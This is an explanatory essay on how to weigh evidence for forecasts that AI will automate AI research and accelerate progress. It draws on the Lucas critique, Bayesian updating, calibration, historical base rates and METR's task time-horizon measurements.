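# What evidence can justify confident forecasts of structural change in AI research and its institutions

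## What is being predicted, and what confidence means

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Many researchers, executives and commentators now predict that AI systems will take over most of this work, that progress in AI will then speed up sharply, and that the companies, markets and laws around the research will change as a result. Others who know the field just as well think these outcomes are possible but see no good reason to expect them. The two groups disagree both about AI and about what evidence could justify confidence in a change that has no exact precedent.

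Some writers use four terms interchangeably, though each names a different prediction. Research automation is the share of AI research and development that AI systems do, with or without human supervision. Acceleration is a rise in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, compared with a stated earlier period. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. Someone can, without contradiction, expect nearly complete research automation and no intelligence explosion.

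### Changes of level and changes of structure

A structural change is a change in the relations that produced past data, not only a rise or fall in the numbers. Suppose a field's yearly output of useful results, *y*, depends on its number of researchers, *x*, by the rule *y = bx*, where *b* is the number of results each researcher produces in a year. If *b* = 2, doubling the number of researchers from 100 to 200 raises output from 200 results to 400. This is a change of level, because the relation between *x* and *y* stays the same. If AI systems then take over much of the work and each researcher produces six results a year, the same 200 researchers produce 1,200. This change is structural, because output rose through a change in *b* while *x* stayed the same.

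A forecaster who has fitted *b* to the old data will predict 400 and miss by 800. Collecting more old data only makes the forecaster surer that *b* is 2. Data from both periods help little. With ten years at *b* = 2, two years at *b* = 6 and a constant number of researchers, the best single estimate is about 2.7, which describes neither period. Economists use the term "structural break" for the point at which *b* shifts.

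The classic account of why such breaks happen comes from macroeconomics. Economists were fitting large statistical models to past data, then using the same fitted numbers to simulate new government policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) objected that those numbers summarise the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, so it changes the numbers too.

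His treatment of the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, shows the mechanism. In Lucas's model, sellers produce more than usual when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake part of a general price rise for higher demand for their own goods. If they have learned to expect an average inflation rate of π, then

output = normal output + *c* × (inflation − π).

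An economist with data from a period of steady π will find a reliable slope *c* and may advise the government to raise output by raising inflation. But if the government permanently raises average inflation by three points, π also rises by three points, the bracket returns to zero, and the extra output disappears. The slope fits the earlier data but does not predict the lasting effect of the policy. Such estimates can also understate a policy's effect. Lucas calculated that a tax credit for investment might stimulate several times as much investment as the standard estimates implied.

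Lucas wrote about policy, but *b* can change in AI research for similar reasons. Companies that come to trust AI systems with experiments will hire different people and buy different equipment. Technology can also change the relation directly, as Lucas acknowledged in a footnote. The tasks that make up research may change too. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, observes that someone who automates a restaurant designs a menu that suits the machines instead of copying each task of the old one. Research may be redesigned in the same way, and then "the share of today's research tasks that AI does" would no longer be a good measure of what has happened.

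The Lucas critique also explains how a trend can forecast well in the short run and still fail later. Lucas considered a model in which the parameters take a small random step each period. A forecaster who relies on recent data will do well a few periods ahead, but the variance of the long-run outcome is infinite. Lucas accepted that his argument seldom mattered for short-term forecasting, but he held that over longer periods, ignoring the systematic causes of drift would bring "large, unpredictable errors". So a trend that has correctly predicted the last five AI models shows that the relation has been drifting slowly, but it is poor evidence about what the relation will be once AI systems do the research.

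David Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, disputes that the Lucas critique explains why forecasts fail in practice. He split the errors of a standard forecasting model into eight components and concluded that systematic failure comes mostly from unanticipated shifts in the average level around which the variables settle. Changes in how strongly one variable responds to another damage forecasts much less and are hard to detect. Hendry simulated a two-variable economy over 120 periods and, halfway through, reversed the sign of three of its four response coefficients. Over 1,000 simulated histories, standard tests for a break detected the change less than a quarter of the time, even at their most powerful. A model fitted to the whole period estimated responses that sometimes matched those before the reversal and sometimes those after it.

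Hendry's variables fluctuated around zero, which hid the change. Where *x* is large and growing, a shift in *b* also moves the average of *y*, so the break is visible. A big enough change in AI research should therefore become visible in its output. But a change may not show in the totals if it affects only a small part of the work, or if it is held back by a bottleneck (an input or task that limits the whole process however fast the rest becomes). A smooth curve is thus only weak evidence that the underlying structure hasn't changed.

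Hendry also shows that when structural breaks occur, crude rules that adapt quickly can forecast better than models built on the true causes, and that such rules regularly win forecasting competitions. A causal account of AI research can therefore be right even if a trend line has forecast well or the account has produced one bad forecast.

Lucas's constructive proposal matters as much for AI as his criticism. He thought economists could forecast behaviour under a new policy if they could estimate how the parameters depend on the policy rule. The equivalent for AI research is evidence about what changes *b*, such as studies of uplift, meaning how much more a person or team gets done with AI help than without it. A longer record of *y* doesn't provide that evidence.

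### A chain of three claims

The predictions about AI research form a chain:

1. AI systems come to do most AI research (the automation claim).
2. Progress in AI therefore accelerates (the acceleration claim).
3. Companies, markets and laws change as a result (the institutional claim).

Evidence that AI will automate research does not by itself show that research will accelerate as a result. In a 100-day project, researchers might spend 60 days on design, coding and analysis, and 40 days waiting for computers to finish training runs. If AI systems do all of the researchers' part at ten times the speed, the project takes 46 days. All the human work is automated, but the project runs only a little more than twice as fast. If better ideas require longer training runs, the gain is smaller. Research can also accelerate without automation, for instance because a company buys many more chips.

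The link between acceleration and institutional change is equally uncertain. A legislature may pass laws because its members expect an acceleration that never comes. Acceleration may also occur without displacing existing firms, because their contracts, customers and capital protect them.

Some invented numbers make the logic exact. Say the automation claim has a probability of 80%, acceleration given automation 60%, and institutional change given both 50%. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24%. Now let overwhelming evidence of automation arrive, so that 80% becomes 100%. The chain rises to 30% and stops there. No further proof that AI systems do research will lift it, because the remaining doubt lies in the later steps. (Institutions may also change by other routes, so 24% is the probability of the chain and not of institutional change as such.)

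Climate scientists have long worked with chains like this. For its Fifth Assessment Report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, instructed its authors to evaluate and report the certainty of each finding separately when one depends on another (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*). An effect can be nearly certain given its cause while the cause itself remains doubtful. For example, an economist may be sure that a tenfold acceleration would disrupt the market for researchers and still think one improbable.

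### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Statements about the future differ in what their authors commit themselves to. The numbers in these examples are again invented.

- A forecast: "There is a 40% chance that AI systems will do more than half of the research work at some leading AI company by the end of 2029."
- A conditional forecast: "If nobody deliberately slows AI development, that chance is 55%."
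- A projection: "If AI systems do 10% of the work in 2026 and the share doubles every year, it will pass one half in 2029."
- A scenario: "In 2028 a company puts AI systems in charge of its experiments; its rivals follow within months, and in 2029 governments begin to license the largest training runs."

A 40% forecast of automation by 2029 and a 55% forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown can both be correct. Suppose a slowdown has a probability of 30% and would cut the chance of automation by 2029 to 5%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 5% = 40%. A newspaper that quotes the 55% without the condition overstates the forecaster's view by 15 percentage points.

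A projection works out what follows from an assumption, and its author need not claim that the assumption will hold. For example, the US Congressional Budget Office's baseline is a detailed projection of federal spending, revenues and deficits over the current year and the next ten, assuming that current tax and spending laws generally stay in place (CBO, 2021). Congress often changes those laws, so the baseline can differ widely from what happens without containing a mistake. Climate scientists make a similar distinction. In the IPCC definitions given in the California Public Utilities Commission's (CPUC) *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, a prediction estimates how the climate will actually evolve, while a projection is a simulated response to a scenario of future emissions. An extrapolated curve of AI capability is likewise a projection until someone argues that the curve will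 continue and says how probable that is.

Scenarios commit their authors to the least. The IPCC's *Glossary* defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on coherent assumptions about driving forces, with the note that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". An author can attach a probability to a scenario, or supplement it with quantitative models as the narrative *AI 2027* does. Unless the author states a probability, readers cannot tell whether the author expects the scenario or thinks it worth a warning.

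A forecast needs terms that somebody can check. Sempere reports that a fellow forecaster knew of at least five different working definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). "Most AI research" is also ambiguous. It could mean most of the hours, tasks, code or decisions, and a forecast could come true years earlier under one meaning than under another.

### Probability and confidence in the evidence

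A confident forecast may be one that gives a high probability, or one whose probability is based on good evidence. The chance that a fair coin lands heads is 50%, and the evidence for that figure is excellent. Someone who has never looked into AI might also give a 50% chance that research will be automated by 2030, with almost no evidence. One good study could change that estimate a lot, whereas a few more tosses would not change the estimate for the coin.

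The IPCC uses separate scales for confidence and likelihood. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high". Authors rate a finding on it by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement among experts and lines of evidence (low, medium or high). The likelihood scale matches words to percentages. Mastrandrea and colleagues state that readers should not interpret confidence as a probability.

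The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets a similar rule in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203. The directive requires analysts to give the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgement, but forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, the flawed analysis that preceded the 2003 war, among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring evaluations of how analysts express uncertainty, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007.

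The percentages behind the words differ between the two institutions:

| Wording | Mastrandrea and colleagues | ODNI |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

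American intelligence analysts would call a 60% chance of research automation "likely", while climate scientists would call it "about as likely as not". No such scale applies to essays about AI, so readers need the number to know what "likely" means in them.

The institutions also differ on what to do when evidence is thin. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should give a probability for an event only when their confidence is high or very high. Where scientists understand the process poorly, authors describe only the evidence and the level of agreement, and may not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. ODNI, by contrast, tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. An analyst under ICD 203 might write: "AI systems will probably do most of the research at one or more companies by 2030. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because it rests mainly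 on what companies report about themselves." An IPCC author with the same evidence would leave out the first sentence. ODNI's practice seems more useful when a question must be answered before better evidence is available, provided that readers remember the confidence level as well as the forecast.

Neither system works by itself. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. The guidance also warns that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from a wrong or incomplete picture of how a system works, and that groups tend to converge on a view and then grow overconfident in it. Both warnings apply directly to structural change. As a partial remedy, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that team members write down their own estimates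 before the discussion starts.

### How much a piece of evidence should move a forecast

Forecasters can use Bayes' theorem to update a probability when they get new evidence. They begin with a prior, often taken from a reference class, the set of past cases that seem most like the present one. The strength of the new evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The calculation is simplest in odds, because the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

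Suppose a forecaster starts with a prior of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, for the claim that research automation will bring a large acceleration. An experiment then produces a result that would turn up 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the new odds are 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The result has roughly tripled the probability, but the claim is still more likely false than true. To go from the 10% prior to 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, the forecaster needs a ratio of 81. Three independent results with a ratio of 4 each multiply to 64, which brings the probability to about 88%.

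Much evidence that looks impressive has a likelihood ratio near 1. For example, we would expect benchmark scores to rise whether or not automation is about to accelerate research, since they rose for years while people did the work. Higher scores may be good evidence of how capable the models are while providing very little evidence that research is about to accelerate.

An outside review of a company's report on its own systems, such as the evaluation organisation METR has done for the AI company Anthropic, is only partly independent evidence. The review may catch errors, but it draws partly on the same data as the report. The forecaster must therefore ask how much more probable the review is if the forecast is right than if it is wrong, *given the report*. If that ratio is 1.2 and the report's own ratio is 4, the two together have a ratio of 4.8, which raises a 10% prior to about 35%. Multiplying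 4 by 4 would raise it to 64%, but would count the shared data twice. This mistake is a particular risk in AI forecasting because many forecasters cite the same few charts.

Bayes' theorem only divides belief among the hypotheses a forecaster has thought of. Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, suspects that in AI the true hypothesis is often missing. His example is the rise of large language models, which observers generally failed to foresee, including people who had thought about AI for years. He does not conclude that forecasters should replace numbers with scenarios, which he thinks may assume even more about how events will unfold. A more modest response is to reserve some probability for "none of the above", which alone makes 99% confidence very hard to justify.

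### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the usual penalty for a probability forecast. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.36. If it does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.16. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

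Squaring the errors penalizes exaggeration. If the evidence supports 60%, a forecaster who says 60% can expect an average score of 0.24. One who says 90% can expect 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

A single failure proves little, though, because events with a 90% chance fail to happen one time in ten. The proper test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. That takes many forecasts, and the automation of AI research will happen once or not at all. The nearest substitute is a forecaster's record on smaller questions, but Sempere explains that this can mislead because always predicting no change scores well until something changes. Suppose an event has a 2% chance each year and happens in the fiftieth. Until then, a person who always said 0% has a perfect record, and a person who said 2% has a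 slightly worse one. After the event, their total scores are 1.00 and 0.98, where lower is better, so fifty years of scoring barely separate the correct forecaster from the one who ruled the event out. A long record of good scores in a stable period is therefore weak evidence of skill at foreseeing structural change.

### Standards of proof

Two people can agree on every number and still disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient, because they apply different standards. Scientific demonstration requires evidence strong enough to persuade people whatever their priors. A sceptic who starts at 1% needs a likelihood ratio of 891 to reach 90%. The balance of probabilities, the usual standard in English civil courts, requires only that a claim be more likely true than false. Someone with a prior of 10% needs a ratio just above 9 to meet it. A fair bet has no threshold. Someone who gives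 a claim a 31% probability should be willing to pay up to 31 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 if the claim comes true, and to sell the ticket for anything more.

The evidence in the worked example above, with its ratio of 4, doesn't prove the forecast or even make it more likely than not, yet a ticket on it is worth 31 dollars. Someone who says the forecast has not been shown and someone who says nobody should ignore a chance of nearly one in three can both be right.

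Betting also has problems when the event is large enough. Sempere notes that winning a bet is worth little if AI brings unimaginable wealth, and that some questions resolve too late for the answer to be useful. As a standard, betting works better for the automation claim, which people can check within a few years, than for the largest institutional changes.

Critics of forecasts of rapid AI progress often demand the kind of evidence expected in public policy, meaning studies that have survived scrutiny and replication. They do not count a vivid story as evidence, and they consider a model's output a guess if its inputs are guesses. They also object to using evidence for one thing as evidence for another, such as treating results on programming tasks as proof of what AI will do in every field. And they point out that money and attention spent on a speculative problem could have gone to one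 with proven remedies.

The reply is that doing nothing is also a decision made under uncertainty, and that weak evidence deserves a small weight rather than none. A 2026 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence makes this argument with unusual sympathy for the other side. It compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence, such as rumour, because rules that everyone can check protect against bias. This also makes science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, roughly eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus. His argument was speculative, but that did not make it wrong. The essay argues that AI is changing too fast for such a slow process, and that the usual norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed". But it opposes simply loosening them, on the grounds that looser standards would be more likely to produce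 vaccine bans than thoughtful AI regulation. The hope is that researchers can reach agreement faster, and on less evidence, than they did on climate or tobacco.

Both sides are right about different claims. Someone who gives a 30% chance that automation will bring a large acceleration should be able to explain why the figure isn't 5% or 60%, but it would be unreasonable to demand replicated trials. Moving from a prior of 10% to 90% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 81, and critics can fairly ask anyone that confident to show it. Confident sceptics can fairly be asked for their evidence too. Moving from 10% down to 1% takes evidence that is eleven times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, and the absence of proof so far is seldom that strong.

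## Historical precedents and base rates

The worked examples above assumed a prior of 10%. In practice, a forecaster usually takes the prior from a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened. If 3 of 20 comparable technologies transformed their field within a decade, the base rate is 15%. The forecaster must first decide which technologies are comparable. To estimate whether AI will take over AI research, a forecaster could look at inventions that scientists deliberately set out to make, or at upheavals on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. AI fits both classes in some respects, and their base rates differ.

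### Seventy years without success

The simplest calculation uses only AI's own record. Researchers usually date the field to a meeting at Dartmouth in 1956, so they have had about 70 years to build human-level AI and have not done it. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such records, the rule of succession. It assumes that every year brings the same unknown chance of success, and that at the outset all values of that chance from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. After *n* years of failure, the chance of failing again next year is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With *n* = 70 this is 71/72, and the chance of failing for ten more years is

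71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81, or about 88%.

That leaves a chance of about 12% that human-level AI arrives in the next ten years.

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, shows why this figure is too high. Before any research has taken place, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Those odds were too optimistic for 1956, given how long ambitious research projects take, and the rule is still too optimistic after 70 years of failure. The early figures also depend on an arbitrary unit of time. Counting in months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%.

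Davidson kept the form of Laplace's rule but replaced its initial 50% with lower figures drawn from reference classes. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in *N*, his formula implies that after 70 years without success, the chance for the next ten years is 10/(*N* + 79). Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2. The first-year chances below are Davidson's, and the last column applies the formula to the ten years from 2026.

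| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None (Laplace's rule) | 1/2 | 12% |
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 8% |
| The same class, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 3% |
| The same class, lower bound | 1/3,000 | 0.3% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 5% |

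Davidson chose 1/300 as his central value. He called all his arguments for these numbers fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

Past failures lower the estimate less than people tend to assume. With *N* = 300, 70 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. A sceptic who points to decades without success therefore relies mostly on a prior belief that the problem was very hard, and needs to defend that belief. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's model, objects that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. This is a fair criticism of the numbers' precision, but anyone who wants to update on new evidence needs a prior, and the choice has large effects. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises Laplace's 12% to 36%, but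 it raises the 3% only to about 10%.

### Counting effort instead of years

A field with thousands of researchers gets more done in a year than a field with fifty, so Davidson repeated the calculation with other definitions of a trial. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years ever spent on AI. The number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and a field growing at that rate completes about four trials a year. Davidson assumed 11% annual growth for AI, which gives about ten trials a year. In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system so far.

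Tom Davidson's 2021 report "Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines" estimates the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. His central estimate was 4% when he measured AI research in calendar years, 8% in researcher-years and 15% in computing power. His overall estimate, which put some initial weight on AGI being impossible, was about 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

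A forecaster who counts research effort must also predict how it will grow. In one of Davidson's calculations, the probability of AGI by 2036 was 7% if the largest training run by then cost $100 million and 13% if it cost $100 billion. His researcher-year estimates extrapolate the field's past growth. If AI systems took over part of the research, effort would grow faster than he assumed, and the same prior would give a higher probability. So even this cautious method depends on how much research AI can do.

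The figures are also for AGI, which is a different event from those in the chain of claims. AI systems could do most AI research before they can do virtually every other cognitive task, which would make the automation claim more likely than AGI by the same date. Davidson also deliberately left out how capable current systems are. He noted in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems were far from AGI. Systems have improved so much since then that by 2026 the omission probably makes those figures too low.

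### Sudden jumps in past technology

How abrupt a change would be is a separate question from how likely it is to arrive. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for abrupt progress in the history of technology and measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it was. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new record of 800 units delivers 100 years' worth of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts classed a jump as large if it was worth at least 100 years, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point plainly departed from it.

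The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found large jumps in 15 of them. In 12 of those, the jumps were also robust, and ten events produced these large, robust jumps. The transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 sped up messages across the ocean by as much as about 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per weight of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of such progress, though they did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective.

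The researchers treat 12 trends in 38, or 32%, as a loose upper bound on the base rate for technology in general, because they had searched for cases that looked discontinuous and asked other people to suggest more. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate check of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have big jumps. If a third of those held up under closer study, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%, and the author suspects that even this is too high. The chance of a jump in a given decade is lower still, at about 1%, because the trends in AI Impacts' sample averaged 0.001 large robust jumps a year.

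AI has had fewer sudden jumps than its reputation suggests. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped even ten years ahead of the previous trend. AlexNet, the neural network whose success in a 2012 image-recognition contest helped start the deep learning boom, didn't produce a jump of that size in the contest's error rates either, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

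How often large jumps occur also seems to depend on what is measured. They occurred in 11 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the 6 that came closer to measuring how well a product served its overall purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could gin in a day. Six trends are too few to establish a firm rule, but the difference is a reason to expect jumps more often on individual AI benchmarks than in the output of AI research.

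The rate of progress can rise sharply with little or no jump, so a low base rate for jumps does not make acceleration improbable. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. In 1956 a new British aircraft beat the airspeed record by only 19 years' worth of earlier progress, but the yearly gain in the record then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour. AI Impacts' percentages count only jumps, so they don't supply a base rate for the acceleration claim.

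AI Impacts considers the default chance of AGI arriving with a jump quite low. It reviewed arguments that AGI differs from other technologies in this respect and found them uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

### The dynamo and the computer

The best-known precedent for slow change is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity, and he returned to the comparison in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half around 1920 and, according to Devine (1983), about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric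 motor.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why electrification was slow to raise factory productivity. Factories had used steam or water power to turn long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Owners had little reason to scrap plants that still worked, so at first they added electric motors to the old system, with each motor turning a shaft for a group of machines. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Engineers could then do without the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Cheap power from large regional utilities, which became available only after about 1914, also helped.

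When productivity gains finally followed electrification, they were large. For three decades, American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of industries. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in 1919 would have predicted a rise of at most 10% or so over the decade, but David and Wright cite an estimate of 76%. This was a structural change, though electricity did not cause all of it. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, real industrial wages had risen by more than half, and employers were reorganising work.

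The dynamo is therefore a precedent for a long delay followed by a surge in adoption. It also shows that slow early adoption is weak evidence about later adoption. Observers in 1899 would have seen a share of about 5% whether or not a surge was coming, so the likelihood ratio of that observation was close to 1.

Computers seemed to repeat the pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output relative to inputs had grown 1.45% a year in 1929–1966 but only 0.04% a year in 1966–1989. David thought the economy was still early in the transition, since computers had spread about as far by the late 1980s as electricity had spread through factories by 1900. Other economists blamed faulty statistics or argued that enthusiasts had oversold the computer. Productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s,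 which David found encouraging but not conclusive.

David used the comparison to argue around 1990 that disappointment with computers was premature. He did not think it showed that a surge had to follow, or when one would, because that depended on decisions firms and governments had yet to make. Where the numbers matched almost exactly, he warned that the match was more likely coincidence than a sign of identical causes.

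His caution applies to AI as well. The cost of rebuilding factories delayed electrification, but an AI company can give its researchers a better model without rebuilding anything. It still has to work out who checks the model's results, and its experiments still need computing power. So the dynamo is a closer precedent for the institutional claim, which concerns thousands of firms with old equipment and habits, than for automation inside the few companies that build the systems.

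### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) extend this history into a general view of AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the view of AI as akin to a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They offer their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. According to a course page at Aalborg University, they predict that AI's effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions are sufficient to keep people in control.

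The argument depends on separating the stages a technology passes through. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of methods such as large language models, the development of products such as AI code editors, early adoption, and the slower adaptation of people and organisations. Fast progress at one stage need not speed up the next. He stresses the gap between models and products, and adds that evaluating a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

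In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of reference class. She accepts that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. The history of the dynamo supports her reasoning, since very different outcomes can follow a slow start. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument is that people and organisations need time to adapt, as they did in the earlier cases. It is unclear how much this applies to AI research, where the inventors of a system are also its first users and the stages lie close together.

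Narayanan and Kapoor have warned against weak evidence in their own favour. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they called this surge strange and asked how reliable people's evidence could be if one product update changed people's view of AI's whole trajectory.

In a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described the framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". This condition makes the framework easier to defend, but people who expect an intelligence explosion are predicting such a discontinuity, so the framework cannot count as evidence against their prediction. To argue against it, he needs his separate explanation, also given in the keynote, of why recursive self-improvement does not greatly worry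 him.

### Faster growth, and research that automates itself

Over a longer period, history gives more support to those who expect acceleration. In a side calculation, Davidson tested what would happen if he started counting attempts in 5000 BC and weighted each year by the growth of the world economy. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then amounted to only 220 years at the average pace of 1956–2020, so growth in the earlier period was on average about a thirtieth as fast.

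Historians usually trace the acceleration of economic growth to the adoption of farming and to the Industrial Revolution. These two cases show that growth can change pace, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often such changes happen. Estimates of ancient output are rough, and both changes took generations. Growth has also not kept accelerating since, as the American slump after 1966 shows. Davidson thought history contained "very few (possibly zero)" developments with an impact comparable to AGI, so he gave this reference class less weight. Whether feedback between ideas and growth caused the past accelerations, and could cause another, is a question for economic models.

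Some writers think that AI research has no close precedent. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, writes that people may soon build a system smart enough to develop its own successor, and that the resulting self-improvement would utterly transform the economy. Clark co-founded Anthropic and so has a stake in the technology, which is a reason to assess his argument rather than rely on his authority. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two automation will expand the effective workforce of each leading AI company from thousands to tens of thousands, and later to hundreds of thousands. By contrast, electricity changed what factory workers could produce without adding researchers to the laboratories that were improving the dynamo.

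Using AI to build better AI has partial precedents. Machine tools make parts for better machine tools, and engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of chips. These feedback loops ran for decades without runaway growth, but people did much of the work and determined their speed. The strongest argument that AI is different is therefore the specific claim that its loop might be the first to run with few people. Researchers can investigate this by measuring which parts of the work still need people and how long those parts take.

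If AI research is unlike earlier technologies, their low base rates are a weaker guide to its future, but that alone does not justify a high forecast. Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure that AI research will behave like earlier technologies, and puts the chance of a large acceleration within ten years at 3% if it does and 30% if it doesn't. The overall probability is 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 30%, or about 11%. Nine of those eleven percentage points come from the second case, for which there are no past examples to count. More historical research could refine the 3%, but only evidence about AI research itself can show which case applies.

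## Extrapolating measured trends in AI capability

Two charts supply most of the direct evidence about the pace of AI progress. METR plots the length of the tasks that leading models can complete, and the research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score per model. Both measures have risen along fairly straight lines for years, and people who expect AI to take over research often extend those lines. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the charts measure, how precisely they measure it, and how closely the tested tasks resemble research.

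### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model spends on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), from METR, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person from about a second to at most 30 hours.

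METR builds each estimate in three steps:

1. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of two and eight hours, that is four hours. Where METR has no reliable timing, a researcher usually estimates one.
2. A model attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.

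The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) amounts to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β). If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model has an 82% chance on a one-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task, and its 80% horizon is only about 71 minutes. Those values roughly describe Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

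A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Each equal step up the chart's logarithmic vertical axis doubles the task length, so a straight line means a constant doubling time.

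| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Before the March 2026 correction |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | Before the correction |
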